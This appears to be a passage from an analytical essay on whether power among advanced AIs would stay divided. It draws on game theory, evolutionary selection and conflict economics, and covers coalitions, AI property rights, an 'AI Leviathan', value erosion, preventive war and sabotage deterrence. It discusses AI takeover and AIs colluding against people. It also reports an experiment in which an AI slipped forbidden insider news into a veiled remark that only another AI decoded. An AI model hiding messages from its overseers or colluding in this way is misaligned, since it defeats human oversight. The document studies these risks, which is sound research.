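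Foresight Institute's book chapter *Welcome New Players* points out that nuclear-armed states would have a reason to attack first if they expected a rival's AI to take over the world soon. This could happen even if such an AI were impossible to build, as long as the states believed a rival would soon have one.

### Property and contracts for AIs

Coalitions can stop a conqueror, but AIs that trade also need a way to settle ordinary disputes. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that under present law, humans and human-level AIs will probably face a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does best by permanently disabling or destroying the other. They propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. Humans and AIs could then make many small, repeated deals that benefit both. The same rights could govern deals between AIs.

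As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the future gains from cooperation can outweigh the gain from a single betrayal. Suppose trade with another AI, B, is worth 10 units a year to an AI called A, while seizing everything B owns would bring A 80 units once, after subtracting A's losses from fighting. If A values each year 0.9 times as much as the one before, trade is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100, and A doesn't attack. At 0.85, trade is worth about 67, and A attacks.

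According to the Foresight Institute, a small player has another reason to uphold the law, which is that the law lets it draw on everyone else's abilities. This reason gets weaker as the player grows. An AI that owned half the economy might do better by rewriting the rules.

*Against Coercion* (2026) would give AIs permanent ownership of their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and of the computing power they need to exist. An AI whose survival was secure would find a violent takeover inefficient. That could satisfy an AI that would fight only because it fears shutdown, but it offers little to one that wants ever more resources. The proposal also leaves open how to count agents that can copy themselves. If an AI made a million copies and each had a right to computing power, the law would have to provide enough for all of them.

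Shared rules also need someone to run the courts. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects AIs to use contracts and courts for their own purposes, and eventually to write, interpret and enforce the law. Human property would then depend partly on AIs continuing to respect it.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, advises against giving AIs any rights for the next several decades, because rights would limit people's ability to influence which AIs survive and spread. This conflicts with Salib and Goldstein's proposal. His advice makes more sense while people still have that influence. Withholding rights can't preserve it once it is lost, and trade may then be one of the few things people can still offer.

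### Making attacks unprofitable

Shared rules are easier to maintain if attacking is unlikely to be worthwhile. An attacker that has to stay hidden may need to succeed at every step, because a single mistake can expose the whole operation. This is the reverse of the common saying that attackers need to succeed only once while defenders have to succeed every time.

Suppose an attacker gains 10 units from a secret attack if nobody traces it and loses 30 if somebody does. The expected gain is positive only if the chance of exposure is below 25%. If each step carries a 5% chance of exposure, the total chance is about 23% for five steps and 26% for six, so adding a sixth step makes the expected gain negative. Larger attacks tend to need more steps and leave more traces, so the most damaging ones may also be the hardest to hide. Potential victims can make attacks less attractive by monitoring more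 closely, by keeping backups so that there is less to gain, or by agreeing to stop trading with anyone caught attacking.

For software, Naam expects defence to win in the long run. In the near term he expects intrusions to get worse, because attackers adapt faster than defenders can install protections. He wants broad access to AI so that defenders everywhere can secure their own systems. He says many current attacks come from people who trick closed commercial models into ignoring their safeguards, so keeping weights secret doesn't prevent them.

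If defence is at least as strong as offence, Millidge thinks a sufficiently large majority of well-behaved AIs could contain and shut down a rogue one, much as societies contain criminals. But he notes that the defences that stop a misaligned AI from harming people would also stop an aligned AI from removing misaligned rivals.

Like retaliation in the repeated game, the 30-unit loss can't deter an AI that expects to destroy every rival at once. It also can't deter one with factories and copies that nobody can find.

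### The AI Leviathan

Hendrycks proposes that cooperating AIs with different goals band together to punish defectors and stop any one AI from exploiting the rest or seizing power. He calls this group an AI "Leviathan", after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's term for a collective with a monopoly on the legitimate use of violence. Its members, including humans, would delegate their power to it in return for protection and order. Hendrycks wants developers to prepare the technical groundwork early, unlike the internet's designers, who left out security, a gap that decades of repairs have not fully closed.

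His model is the reverse dominance hierarchy, the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's term for a group that, in effect, dominates anyone who tries to dominate it. Among capuchin monkeys, the strongest male eats first and mates with whichever females he chooses. Humans could resist dominant males because weapons let the weak kill the strong and several people could combine against a bully. The group's members may all want to rule, but they would rather be equals than live under somebody else.

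The comparison has limits, some of which Hendrycks points out. A spear can kill the strongest man in a band, but a robust AI may have no comparable weakness. The Leviathan also becomes useless if one agent is stronger than all the others combined. Ten AIs with 10 units of strength each can restrain any one member, but if one has 55 and the other nine have 5 each, the nine can't restrain it. Hendrycks warns that power is often this concentrated, and gives the example of eight billionaires who own as much as the poorest half of humanity. After people took up farming, chiefs and kings also came to rule many societies that had been egalitarian.

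Boehm's bands had no permanent ruler, whereas Hobbes wanted people to submit to a sovereign. An AI Leviathan that could overrule every member and fend off any challenge would be close to a singleton in Bostrom's sense. One that formed only when somebody tried to take over would leave power divided, but it might form too late to stop the attempt.

Dividing the coalition is one way to stop it from becoming a ruler. The Foresight Institute's chapter takes the US Constitution as a model, because it gave officials limited powers and set institutions against one another. Evans and colleagues apply this idea to AI. A labour department's AI could audit a company's hiring software, for example, and a court's AI could check whether the executive's AI meets constitutional standards. But if these AIs were all copies of one model, they might share the same flaws and aims. The checks would be more convincing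 if the AIs came from different developers and were trained differently.

Even a well-divided coalition could turn on humans. Hendrycks says that helping AIs cooperate would be catastrophic if they decided to collude against people, so he doesn't want the Leviathan to be fully independent of humans. People might not notice the collusion. The Foresight Institute describes an experiment by De Witt and colleagues in which an AI had bad inside news about Microsoft that it was not supposed to reveal. When asked about investing, it mentioned clouds on the horizon. Human readers couldn't decipher the remark, but a second AI worked out the bad news from it.

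Hendrycks hopes for a relationship like the one between corals and the algae that live inside them. The coral provides shelter and nutrients, and the algae supply as much as 90% of the organic material they make. But advanced AIs would need little from humans and could work more efficiently without them, so developers would have to build in the dependence, perhaps by designing AIs that function properly only if people are doing well. Hendrycks expects evolutionary pressure to overcome this dependence eventually and suggests it mainly as a short-term measure. If it failed, humans could end up like B in the coalition example, with the stronger powers keeping the peace by dividing up what humans own.

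### Whether history supports plurality

In his July essay, Naam argues that plural societies have proved resilient and have done the most for people's freedom and well-being. He says the fear of concentrated power is based on more than a century of history, while the fear of runaway AI is based largely on thought experiments. He therefore places the burden of proof on those who want a singleton.

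The record he cites is good evidence that concentrated power is dangerous, but much weaker evidence that power among AIs will stay divided. The record also contains no singletons, since even the worst dictators of the twentieth century had foreign rivals.

In a 2026 speech covered by the Rational Optimist Society's *Ridley*, the science writer Matt Ridley argued that viruses and great white sharks have never taken over because other species competing for the same living hold them in check. He expects AIs to form the same kind of ecosystem. But his argument overlooks the obvious exception of humans. They also had competitors and predators, and now they and their livestock outweigh all wild mammals many times over.

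A more general objection is that the systems we can observe today are the ones that survived. Suppose a thousand systems of rival powers form, of which 900 collapse within a century and 100 last indefinitely. Someone who arrives after two centuries would find only the 100 stable systems and might conclude that such systems nearly always last, even though a new one has only a 10% chance of lasting. A world of powerful AIs would be a new system, so the failures matter as much as the survivors. Failures in nature include Lake Victoria, which lost a large share of its hundreds of cichlid species after people introduced the Nile perch, and Guam, where the brown tree snake wiped out most of the forest birds.

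Political history includes cases where power stayed divided among rivals and cases where it became concentrated. European coalitions defeated Louis XIV and Napoleon, and no state has ever conquered the whole continent. But by a common count Europe had about 500 more or less independent political units in 1500 and only about 25 in 1900. In China, the state of Qin had six main rivals, which sometimes allied against it, but it conquered the last of them in 221 BC.

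The survivorship objection means that the case for plurality among AIs has to rest on reasons for stability that would still apply to them, but it doesn't show that plurality would fail. Some of the reasons that apply to humans probably wouldn't apply to AIs. Even a tyrant needs other people's cooperation, because no person can farm, fight and govern alone, but an AI might be able to use copies of itself. Balancing against a leader is more likely to apply, since it requires only that the others notice the danger in time, are stronger together than the leader, and manage to act together.

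Distance could eventually help protect AIs from one another as well. Millidge thinks that war between distant regions of space would mostly favour the defender, so once different AIs had settled different regions, none could easily remove the others. But settling those regions could take thousands or even millions of years. If one AI became strong enough before then to stop the others from launching ships, it could claim almost everything within reach, even if its rivals survived on Earth.

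## The case that competition wears away the values AIs start with

AIs could lose most of what they wanted even if none of them conquered the others and all of them respected property and kept their contracts. An AI that spends income on things it values grows more slowly than one that spends everything on growing, so given enough time, the second kind could own nearly everything.

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls this kind of result an evolutionary future, a future in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The definition does not require the result to be bad. It excludes compromises that leave everyone half satisfied and competition that somebody set up for a purpose, such as elections.

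Assadi's historical example is farming. Farmers got more food from a piece of land than hunter-gatherers did, so they had larger populations and tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Early farmers were sicker and worse nourished than the people they replaced, so most people would probably have voted against the change, but nobody could have held a vote. The example involves a good deal of fighting, though, so it doesn't show that the same would happen under rules that protect property.

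### What selection needs

Natural selection changes a population of AIs if the AIs differ from one another, their successors resemble them, and some kinds grow or spread faster than others. This doesn't require biology, or an AI that wants to reproduce.

Hendrycks expects AI development to meet these conditions because companies will give their AIs different goals and limits, and will copy whichever designs do best. One company might tell its AI never to break the law, while another tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI may seldom break the law, but it has every option the first one has, plus the illegal ones. If it judges the risks well, it will earn more, and other companies will imitate it. Hendrycks thinks this process favours AIs that spread themselves with little regard for people, even if some developers succeed in building altruistic ones.

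Hendrycks also describes an optimistic scenario in which one careful company supplies nearly all human-level AI. Selection then has little effect because the AIs hardly differ. He considers this scenario very unlikely.

A numerical example shows how fast selection can work. Call an AI together with all its copies and successors a lineage. Lineage A starts with 99% of all resources and lineage B with 1%. Either could grow 10% a period by reinvesting all its income. B does this, while A spends half its income on what it values and grows 5%. A starts out 99 times as large, and each period its lead shrinks by a factor of 1.10/1.05, so the two are level after

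ln 99 / ln(1.10/1.05) ≈ 99 periods.

After another 99 periods, A has 1% and B has 99%. If A spends less, it lasts longer:

| Share of income A spends on its values | A's growth per period | Periods until B is level |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 5% | about 99 |
| A fifth | 8% | about 250 |
| A tenth | 9% | about 500 |
| A hundredth | 9.9% | about 5,000 |

A bigger head start helps surprisingly little. Even if B began with one millionth of all resources, it would draw level with a half-spending A after about 297 periods. These periods need not be years. Hendrycks points out that selection depends on the number of generations, and that several generations of AIs could fit into a few minutes.

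But when B catches up, A still has about 125 times what it started with, so it has lost nothing if it only wanted a fixed number of gardens. A's falling share matters if it wants as much as possible of something limited, or if B can use its greater size to take what A has. Once everything has an owner and every owner can defend its property, B can expand only by buying, and A never has to sell if it spends no more than its income. The argument for erosion is therefore strongest while agents can still race for unclaimed resources, or where large agents can take from small ones.

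### Copied minds and colonists

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson considered what would happen if people could copy a human mind into a computer before anyone had built human-level AI. He argued that once copying is fast and cheap, Darwinian evolution could again become a powerful influence on human values. Suppose a copy costs $10 a day to run and can earn $50. Some minds will refuse to make copies that must work all day to pay for their existence, but others will be glad to, and they can keep copying themselves until the wage falls close to $10. Most minds would then value life even when it is hard or short. Hanson still expected total wealth to rise.

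Hanson's later book *The Age of Em* describes such a world in detail. Emulated minds, or "ems", work most of the time for wages near subsistence. Most are temporary copies that are deleted after a short task. A critique on the economics website Econlib (2016) suggests that employers would mostly copy the most robot-like people, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. Hanson often assumes that ems will behave as humans typically do, but a tiny, carefully chosen group of humans may not be typical. If the critique is right, selection would change the population more than the book suggests.

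The most extreme version comes from Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), which describes a future where evolution eliminates everything we care about while still producing complex, intelligent organisation. As Assadi recounts, digital minds might even lose conscious experience if it didn't help them compete. The economy could then keep growing with nobody there to enjoy it. Nobody knows whether competition could eliminate consciousness in this way, so this is only a possibility.

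Selection could also act on expansion through space. Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) models colonies that send out probes, called seeds, to found further colonies. The first seed to reach a star gets it. Suppose each colony at the frontier launches 1,000 seeds and 10 survive to found new colonies. That is more than the frontier needs to keep going, so some colonies can launch earlier or send faster seeds, even though they lose more of them. Their descendants pull ahead and become the new frontier. This continues until, on average, only one seed from each colony survives. By then the leading colonists are travelling at the highest average speed they can sustain, whatever their ancestors wanted.

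According to Hanson, this happens only if the colonists' values vary or can change, each colony is free to act on its own values, nobody can enforce property rights in unclaimed stars, and the process runs long enough for selection to dominate. The number of generations matters a great deal. *Space races* contrasts Hanson's model, in which settlers make many short hops, with settlement by long-range probes, which takes only a few generations and gives selection much less time to work.

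According to Hanson (2008), whether our descendants strip their surroundings as fast as they can or leave them mostly undisturbed depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial period.

### Production that nobody steers

Competition can act on companies and governments as well as on AIs. Andrew Critch's essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) describes a scenario in which companies, one after another, hand over their management to AIs because doing so makes them more productive. The automated companies come to trade mainly with each other, and people lose track of what the economy is producing and why. Eventually the economy uses up resources that humans need to live, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen. No single AI plans this, and removing one company would change little because others would take over its work.

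Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a broader process of this kind in 2025 and called it gradual disempowerment. In the summary given by Jedlička (2026) in *Why do we need social singularity?*, AIs would replace human workers and then human decision-makers in the economy. AI-made content would flood the culture and change how it evolves. Governments would become effective bureaucracies run by AI, with no way for citizens to take part. Institutions would slowly stop serving people, and the change would be effectively irreversible.

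Hendrycks's argument helps explain why people might go along with it. At first they check an AI's work carefully. After months without having to correct it, they drop the checks to save money, and later they give the AI vaguer instructions, a bank account and the power to hire and fire. A company that refuses to do this loses business to companies that do. Each step can make sense to the people who take it, even if they would dislike the eventual result.

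Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, finds such smooth declines implausible. He says gradual scenarios include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that would slow things down, above all from people who object. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–12, farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and workers in creative industries have recently gone on strike for protection against AI. The workers AI displaces are often highly skilled, which may make them better at organising. Jedlička thinks a bloc of people whose livelihoods depend on AI could end up in open conflict with a bloc of those who have lost out. This conflict could begin before very advanced AI exists, if enough people act on the belief that it is coming.

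He also doubts that AI will spread the same way everywhere. The European Union has a tradition of regulating markets and protecting workers, China's government keeps tight control over deployment, and the United States relies mostly on voluntary measures.

Jedlička's criticism makes a uniform, unopposed decline seem less likely, but it weakens the argument about selection less. The machine-breakers did not stop mechanisation, and Jedlička says their direct impact was often short-lived. Differences between countries also supply the variation that selection needs. If a cautious bloc grows 9% a year while a less cautious one grows 10%, the cautious bloc falls behind unless its caution pays off in some other way, perhaps by avoiding disasters. Resistance would probably have to win in all the leading countries, or lead to an agreement between them, while employers and armies still needed people.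 Jedlička doesn't claim that it will. He accepts that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order, and he warns against assuming that societies will correct themselves in time just because they often have before.

### Growing now and spending later

Lineage A in the numerical example loses because it spends half its income as it grows. If it cares about the distant future, it can instead copy B's strategy of reinvesting everything while growth matters, and spend on its values afterwards.

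Suppose growth has to stop after 200 periods because nothing is left to claim. A ends up with less than 1% of all resources if it spends half its income throughout, but still has 99% if it waits until growth stops before spending. B gains nothing from its narrower values, since A can use any growth strategy that B can.

Reinvesting takes patience. A unit that A reinvests becomes 1.1 units a period later, so waiting is worthwhile if A values a unit next period at more than about 0.91 of a unit now. Competition would still weed out impatient AIs, but not necessarily those that are generous or love music.

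Space colonisation suits the strategy well, because instructions about what to do afterwards would add almost nothing to the large amount of information needed to build and guide a probe. Even if they slowed a probe by one part in a trillion, it would be only a hundredth of a light-year behind after travelling ten billion light-years. The race would also end eventually, because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach and leaves only a limited number available to anyone.

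An AI that wants to look after people who are alive now can't postpone the spending. But this may not cost much, because keeping a given population alive takes a fixed amount, not a fixed share of income. Suppose A starts with 99 units and B with 1, both grow 10% a period, and A pays 1 unit at the end of every period to support humanity while B pays nothing. In the long run A is as rich as if it had started with 89 units and paid nothing. Its share settles at about 98.9%, and B never catches up. (A lineage with fewer than 10 units could not afford this and would shrink to nothing.) An AI can therefore afford to support a fixed number of people if it starts out rich enough. If the number of people grows as fast as the economy, the cost never shrinks as a share of income, and an AI that pays it keeps losing ground to one that doesn't.

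### When waiting stops working

If growth never stops mattering, A would reinvest everything forever and never start spending, so its behaviour would be indistinguishable from B's. This could happen even after all territory has an owner, if each lineage must keep putting its whole income into weapons to hold on to what it has.

Waiting also fails if A's values change before it acts on them. Assadi gives three reasons to think AIs could avoid this: they can correct copying errors, they need not age or die, and their owners might be able to reset them to an earlier state if their goals drift. Exact copying is therefore probably safe. Redesign is more dangerous, because an AI that builds a smarter successor may be unable to tell whether the successor shares its values. If each redesign has a 1% chance of changing the values, the chance that they survive unchanged falls to about half after 69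 redesigns.

A could test each new design before trusting it, but if testing uses a tenth of A's income, A grows 9% and B overtakes it after about 500 periods, just as if A had spent the money on gardens. B may be able to skip most of the tests because it is content with any powerful successor that resembles it even slightly. Competition would then favour lineages that care little about what they become. This advantage would last only as long as redesign continues. If technology eventually approaches physical limits, little will be left to redesign, and a careful lineage that has survived until then may be safe.

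Patient AIs can also destroy much of the resources they want for later by racing to claim them. Suppose two AIs want to claim 100 units of unowned resources. If both expand at a moderate pace, each gets 50. If both race, they burn 40 units as fuel and get 30 each. If only one races, it gets 70 and the other gets 10. This is another prisoner's dilemma, and patience doesn't solve it, because both AIs race in order to have more later. Retaliation in later rounds may not help either, since the units can be claimed only once. If both race, both keep their values but together have 40 fewer units to use in pursuing them.

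Assadi considers three conditions that could each prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that are profitable but unwanted. Several powers could reach the same result by agreement. (Hendrycks's proposed AI Leviathan could take either form.) Finally, defence could be so much easier than attack that each community could live as it liked and ignore its faster-growing neighbours.

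His example of agreement without a government comes from Alanya, a Turkish fishing town. In the 1970s its fishers limited the number of licences, divided the sea into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. They did the monitoring themselves, which was presumably easier because they could see one another's boats. But colonists light-years apart would learn about a breach years after it happened.

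The modern world may make the danger look smaller than it is. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, which is probably an economic disadvantage, yet they have survived. Assadi gives two reasons why countries can survive such choices now but might not always be able to. People are far richer than they need to be to survive, so they can make uncompetitive choices, and technology changes so quickly that the conditions favouring any one way of life disappear before it can displace the rest. If growth and invention both eventually slow down, the most competitive ways of life will have time to displace the others.

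Assadi doesn't estimate how likely an evolutionary future is, but he suggests a way to set a minimum probability. For example, someone might think there is a 50% chance of no lasting world government, a 50% chance of no strong agreement between the powers if there is no such government, and a 50% chance of no strong advantage for defence if there is neither. The probability that all three safeguards are missing would then be 12.5%. That figure is a minimum only if competition is certain to decide the future without them, and it may not be, because AIs that can wait without losing their values might still get much of what they want.

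## The case that conflict becomes permanent

A race for unowned resources wastes some of them once, but AIs that fight or arm themselves against one another could keep wasting resources for as long as they exist. It isn't obvious why intelligent agents would do this when, as in the earlier example of A and B, a settlement can leave both sides better off than a war.

Political scientists face the same puzzle about states. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that an explanation of war has to show why the two sides couldn't find a peaceful deal that both preferred. It isn't enough that a state expects to gain from war, or that no world government exists to prevent it. He considers three explanations: each side has private information and an incentive to misrepresent it, the sides can't trust each other to keep a deal, or they want something that can't be divided.

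### Why rational agents might fight

Suppose A and B again dispute 100 units, and a war would destroy 20 of them. If each AI believes it has a 70% chance of winning the remaining 80, each expects 56 units from a war. Those expectations add up to 112, so no division of the 100 units can give both AIs as much as they expect from fighting. If they are equally optimistic, this happens whenever each puts its own chances above 62.5%.

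Two rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate, so in principle A and B could solve this problem by telling each other what they know. But each would get better terms by seeming stronger than it is, and each knows this about the other. Fearon analyses a model in which one side makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand without knowing how strongly the other wants to avoid war. If some announcement reliably led to a gentler demand, every opponent would make it, so it would carry no information. The demand and the risk of war are therefore the same as they would be without any announcement.

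Evidence of strength would be more convincing than talk, but showing it can remove the advantage it demonstrates. If A proves its strength by revealing a flaw in B's software, B will then repair the flaw.

Private information explains how wars begin better than it explains why some of them last. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) cites Fearon's observation that after a few years of civil war, fighters on both sides usually understand each other's capabilities and resolve. Yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, and 39 lasted at least ten. Wars between states tend to be much shorter, and the 78 fought between 1816 and 1985 lasted about 15 months on average. AIs might stay ignorant of each other for longer than human fighters do. If one AI upgrades itself every month, what its opponent learned from last month's fighting may no longer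 be true.

Fearon finds indivisible stakes the least convincing of the three explanations. Two princes can't split a throne, but one could pay the other to give up his claim, or they could take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts without a war. Powell adds that even when the sides can't divide the prize or pay for it, both would prefer a lottery to a war. If A and B are equally strong, a lottery for all 100 units is worth 50 to each, while a war is worth 40. Indivisibility then becomes a problem of trust, because the loser of the draw gets nothing and could still expect 40 from fighting, so it has no reason to accept the result.

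### A power shift in numbers

Trust can fail even if both AIs know everything about each other and neither is especially aggressive. Suppose A would win a war today with probability 0.7, but B is about to start using a large data centre that will cut A's chance to 0.3. Both want to use the 100 units tomorrow.

If A attacks today, it expects 0.7 × 80 = 56 units. If A waits, B will have a 0.7 chance of winning tomorrow and can insist on 56 units. That would leave A with 44, so A attacks today.

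Both AIs would do better under a deal that gave A 60 units than in a war today. B expects only 24 from such a war, so it would gladly promise A the 60. But A knows that tomorrow B could threaten war and take back part of what it had promised. A therefore can't rely on the promise unless B can bind itself in advance, and a later section examines how AIs might do this. Fearon emphasises that the declining side in such a case fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. A can have this fear even if it doesn't expect B to attack.

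Powell's analysis gives a simple test for when this happens, if both sides care enough about the future. The declining side attacks if

size of the shift × share that survives a war > share that a war destroys.

In the example, 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, which is more than 0.20. A would not attack if its chance of winning were going to fall by less than 0.25, or if a war destroyed more than about 29% of the resources. B can therefore protect itself by growing less. If it uses only part of the new data centre, and A's chance falls only to 0.5, A has no reason to attack. Fearon thinks European states sometimes did something similar when they gained territory and let their rivals make compensating gains.

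B might also be able to prevent a war by giving A a larger share up front. Suppose there are 100 units to divide every year, a war would destroy a fifth of each year's supply, and A values all years equally. A would get an average of 56 units a year by fighting. B could offer A all 100 units this year and 44 a year after that. Compared with fighting, A would gain 44 units this year and lose 12 in each later year, so the gain would cover its losses for three later years but not four. B would find it very hard to prevent a war this way if A were an AI that expects to exist for thousands of years and cares about all of them.

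Fearon's main historical example is the First World War. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, and Russia couldn't credibly promise to stay restrained in the Balkans once it was stronger. He thinks this made Germany more willing to risk a war, though he doesn't think it caused the war by itself.

A first-strike advantage has the same effect as a power shift. If whichever AI attacked first would win with probability 0.7, each would expect 56 units from attacking, and no division could satisfy both. Powell treats this as a sudden shift in power, because an AI that holds back lets the advantage pass to its rival. The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's explanations to the period before advanced AI arrives and concludes that commitment problems in particular add to a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

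These arguments explain why a war might start, but not why it would become permanent. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that existing accounts of the commitment problem don't explain how wars end. If A attacks because B is about to become stronger, A's reason for fighting disappears only when B can no longer grow, and the obvious way to ensure that is to destroy B. The power-shift example is therefore more likely to produce a singleton than a lasting conflict, unless neither AI can destroy the other.

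### When nobody can win

In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1995) defines anarchy as a system in which participants can seize and defend resources without regulation from above. He regards it as a fragile order that arises by itself. It lasts only if extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns and everyone's income stays above the minimum needed to survive. Otherwise it breaks down into a hierarchy or some other organised system, or into formless disorder.

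Economists describe the returns to fighting with a number called decisiveness, *m*. In the standard formula, which Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006) explain in *Economics of Conflict*, A's chance of winning is

A's effort^*m* / (A's effort^*m* + B's effort^*m*).

If A makes twice as much effort as B, it wins 59% of the time when *m* is 0.5, 67% when *m* is 1 and 89% when *m* is 3. A low *m* means that luck, or anything else unrelated to effort, strongly influences the result. The formula can also describe how two sides divide what they are fighting over.

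Decisiveness (*m*) matters so much because the side that gains resources can use them in the next round of fighting. Suppose A starts with 60 units and B with 40, making A 1.5 times as large, and both always spend the same fraction of their resources on fighting. If *m* is 0.5, A is 1.22 times as large as B after one round and 1.11 times after two, and the two sides continue to converge. If *m* is 1.5, A is 1.84 times as large after one round, 2.5 times after two and about 100 times after six. A lead therefore tends to shrink when *m* is below 1, so the conflict can continue, while even a small lead grows when *m* is above 1, until one side has nearly everything.

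The same reasoning shows how much a lasting conflict would cost. Suppose *N* equally capable agents compete for a fixed stock of resources, and each spends a fraction *f* of what it holds on fighting and the rest on production. Once holdings have settled down, A's holdings relative to B's are

(A's *f* / B's *f*)^(*m*/(1 − *m*)).

When *m* is 0.5, the exponent is 1, so an agent that fights 10% harder than a rival ends up with holdings 10% larger than the rival's. When *m* is 0.9, the exponent is 9, and the same extra effort makes its holdings 136% larger.

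Each agent now has to weigh production against fighting. Raising *f* by 1% of its current value reduces an agent's production by *f*/(1 − *f*) per cent for a given amount of resources. It also increases the agent's share of the resources by *m*/(1 − *m*) × (*N* − 1)/*N* per cent. The last factor is there because an agent can take resources only from the others. In equilibrium the two effects are equal, which gives

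*f* = *m*(*N* − 1)/(*N* − *m*).

For two agents, the share spent on fighting is one third when *m* is 0.5 and 82% when *m* is 0.9. If there are 100 units in total and each unit used for production yields one unit of income, the results are:

| Decisiveness | Agents | Share spent on fighting | Income of each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 33% | 33.3 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 44% | 11.1 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 47% | 5.3 |
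| 0.9 | 2 | 82% | 9.1 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 88% | 2.4 |

Suppose an agent needs 10 units of income to survive. When *m* is 0.5, five agents can fight forever but ten can't. When *m* is 0.9, not even two can. As *m* approaches 1, the agents spend almost everything on fighting, so the most wasteful conflicts that can last are those closest to producing a winner.

These figures depend on what the agents are fighting over. In Skaperdas (2005), *Anarchy*, two countries fight over finished goods instead of the resources that produce them. A country that arms more leaves less for the winner to take, which discourages it from arming. If the two countries are equal, the share spent on arms is *m*/(1 + *m*). That is still one third when *m* is 0.5, but only 47% when *m* is 0.9. AIs that extort one another's output might therefore waste much less than AIs that capture one another's chips and power stations.

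Skaperdas's model also gives a reason why a more capable AI might fail to win. Suppose A and B have equal resources, A is four times as productive as B, and *m* is 1. A gives up four times as much output as B for each hour it spends on weapons, so in equilibrium it builds half as many weapons and wins a third of the time. Skaperdas warns against taking this literally, since the result depends on how the model describes production. But a leading AI could face a mild version of the same problem if its lead were in useful work rather than fighting.

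Hirshleifer's conclusion also assumes that each side acts as a unit. In *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, the economist Kjell Hausken (2006) found that anarchy among groups whose members free-ride on one another can be more stable than Hirshleifer's analysis suggests. A small change to the calculation shows why free riding might have this effect. Suppose two groups of ten fight over resources, and members share their group's resources equally but each keep what they produce. A member who fights for an extra hour loses an hour's output and gets only a tenth of the group's gain. When *m* is 0.9, the share spent on fighting falls from 82% to about 31%, which could keep everyone's income above the minimum.

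The right value of *m* for AIs is unknown, so these percentages are not forecasts. In 2006, Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of how effort affects the chance of victory, even for human wars.

### Armed peace

A conflict can be permanent without any battles. In Skaperdas's account, two sides often settle under the threat of war and divide their output roughly according to who would win. They still have to pay for the weapons that make the threat believable.

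In *Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, Emerson Niou and Peter Ordeshook (1990) modelled states that care only about resources and form alliances that nobody enforces, to study whether such a world could protect its members. Roughly, they found that a balance of power can preserve any state that is able to turn some losing coalition into a winning one. Suppose four AIs have 40, 30, 25 and 5 units of strength, and a coalition needs more than half to win. Any two of the largest three can win together. The smallest can't change the result of any contest, so the others can divide it up without weakening their own position.

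A threatened AI may also be able to protect itself by giving some of its strength to an attacker. Suppose A has 40 units, B and C have 30 each, and A and C are planning to attack B. If B gives A 10 units, A has exactly half the total. C must now keep A from gaining any more, because with more than half A could defeat everyone else. A has no reason to help C without gaining something, so they don't attack, and B survives with 20 units. But this peace lasts only while relative strength stays the same. If A grows even slightly faster than the others, it will soon have more than half.

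Patience can also undermine armed peace. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that care more about the future find it easier to cooperate. But Garfinkel and Skaperdas point out that such agents can be more likely to fight when victory would permanently change the balance of power. Powell describes a related case in which deterring an enemy forever costs more than trying to eliminate it.

Suppose A and B hold 50 units each and spend a third of them on weapons, which leaves each with about 33 units a year. A war would use up a full year's income for both and permanently destroy 20 units. The winner would then have 80 units a year and no need for weapons. At even odds, each side can expect an average of 40 units a year from fighting, starting next year. An AI prefers war if it values next year's income at more than about 83% of this year's. If half of all wars ended in a draw and a return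 to armed peace, that threshold would rise to about 91%. Very patient AIs might therefore tolerate an arms race only if they doubted that anyone could win a war, or if they could agree to disarm.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that made an aggressive bid to dominate the world with AI would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the project, perhaps with covert cyberattacks at first and with physical attacks on data centres if those failed. The proposal concerns states, but powerful AIs could deter one another in the same way.

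Sabotage is a smaller-scale version of the preventive war in the power-shift example. A loses 12 units if it lets B's new data centre come into use, because its share falls from 56 to 44. If A uses up 2 units on an attempt at sabotage, the attempt is worth making whenever its chance of success is above one in six. B can rebuild, so A may have to attack again next year, and B has the same reason to attack A's projects. If each would do worse by stopping alone, they are in stable conflict, though it is much less destructive than open war.

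Critics doubt that states could reliably tell how close a rival's project was to success, or agree on what counts as a bid for dominance. Developers could also hide a project or spread it over many sites, and a state that suffered sabotage might retaliate against something other than a data centre. But sabotage doesn't have to succeed every time to discourage an expensive project.

However, deterring most projects is much easier than keeping the peace forever. If a rival has a 5% chance each year of finishing a decisive project undetected, the arrangement has only about a 36% chance of lasting twenty years. The critics' doubts about detection are therefore especially serious for anyone who hopes sabotage could be more than a temporary measure.

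### What changes when AIs do the fighting

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the bargaining model to a conflict between humans and AIs of roughly human-level power. He thinks the usual causes of war would be especially strong in such a conflict. Some of his reasons also apply to conflicts among AIs, but others depend on differences between AIs and people.

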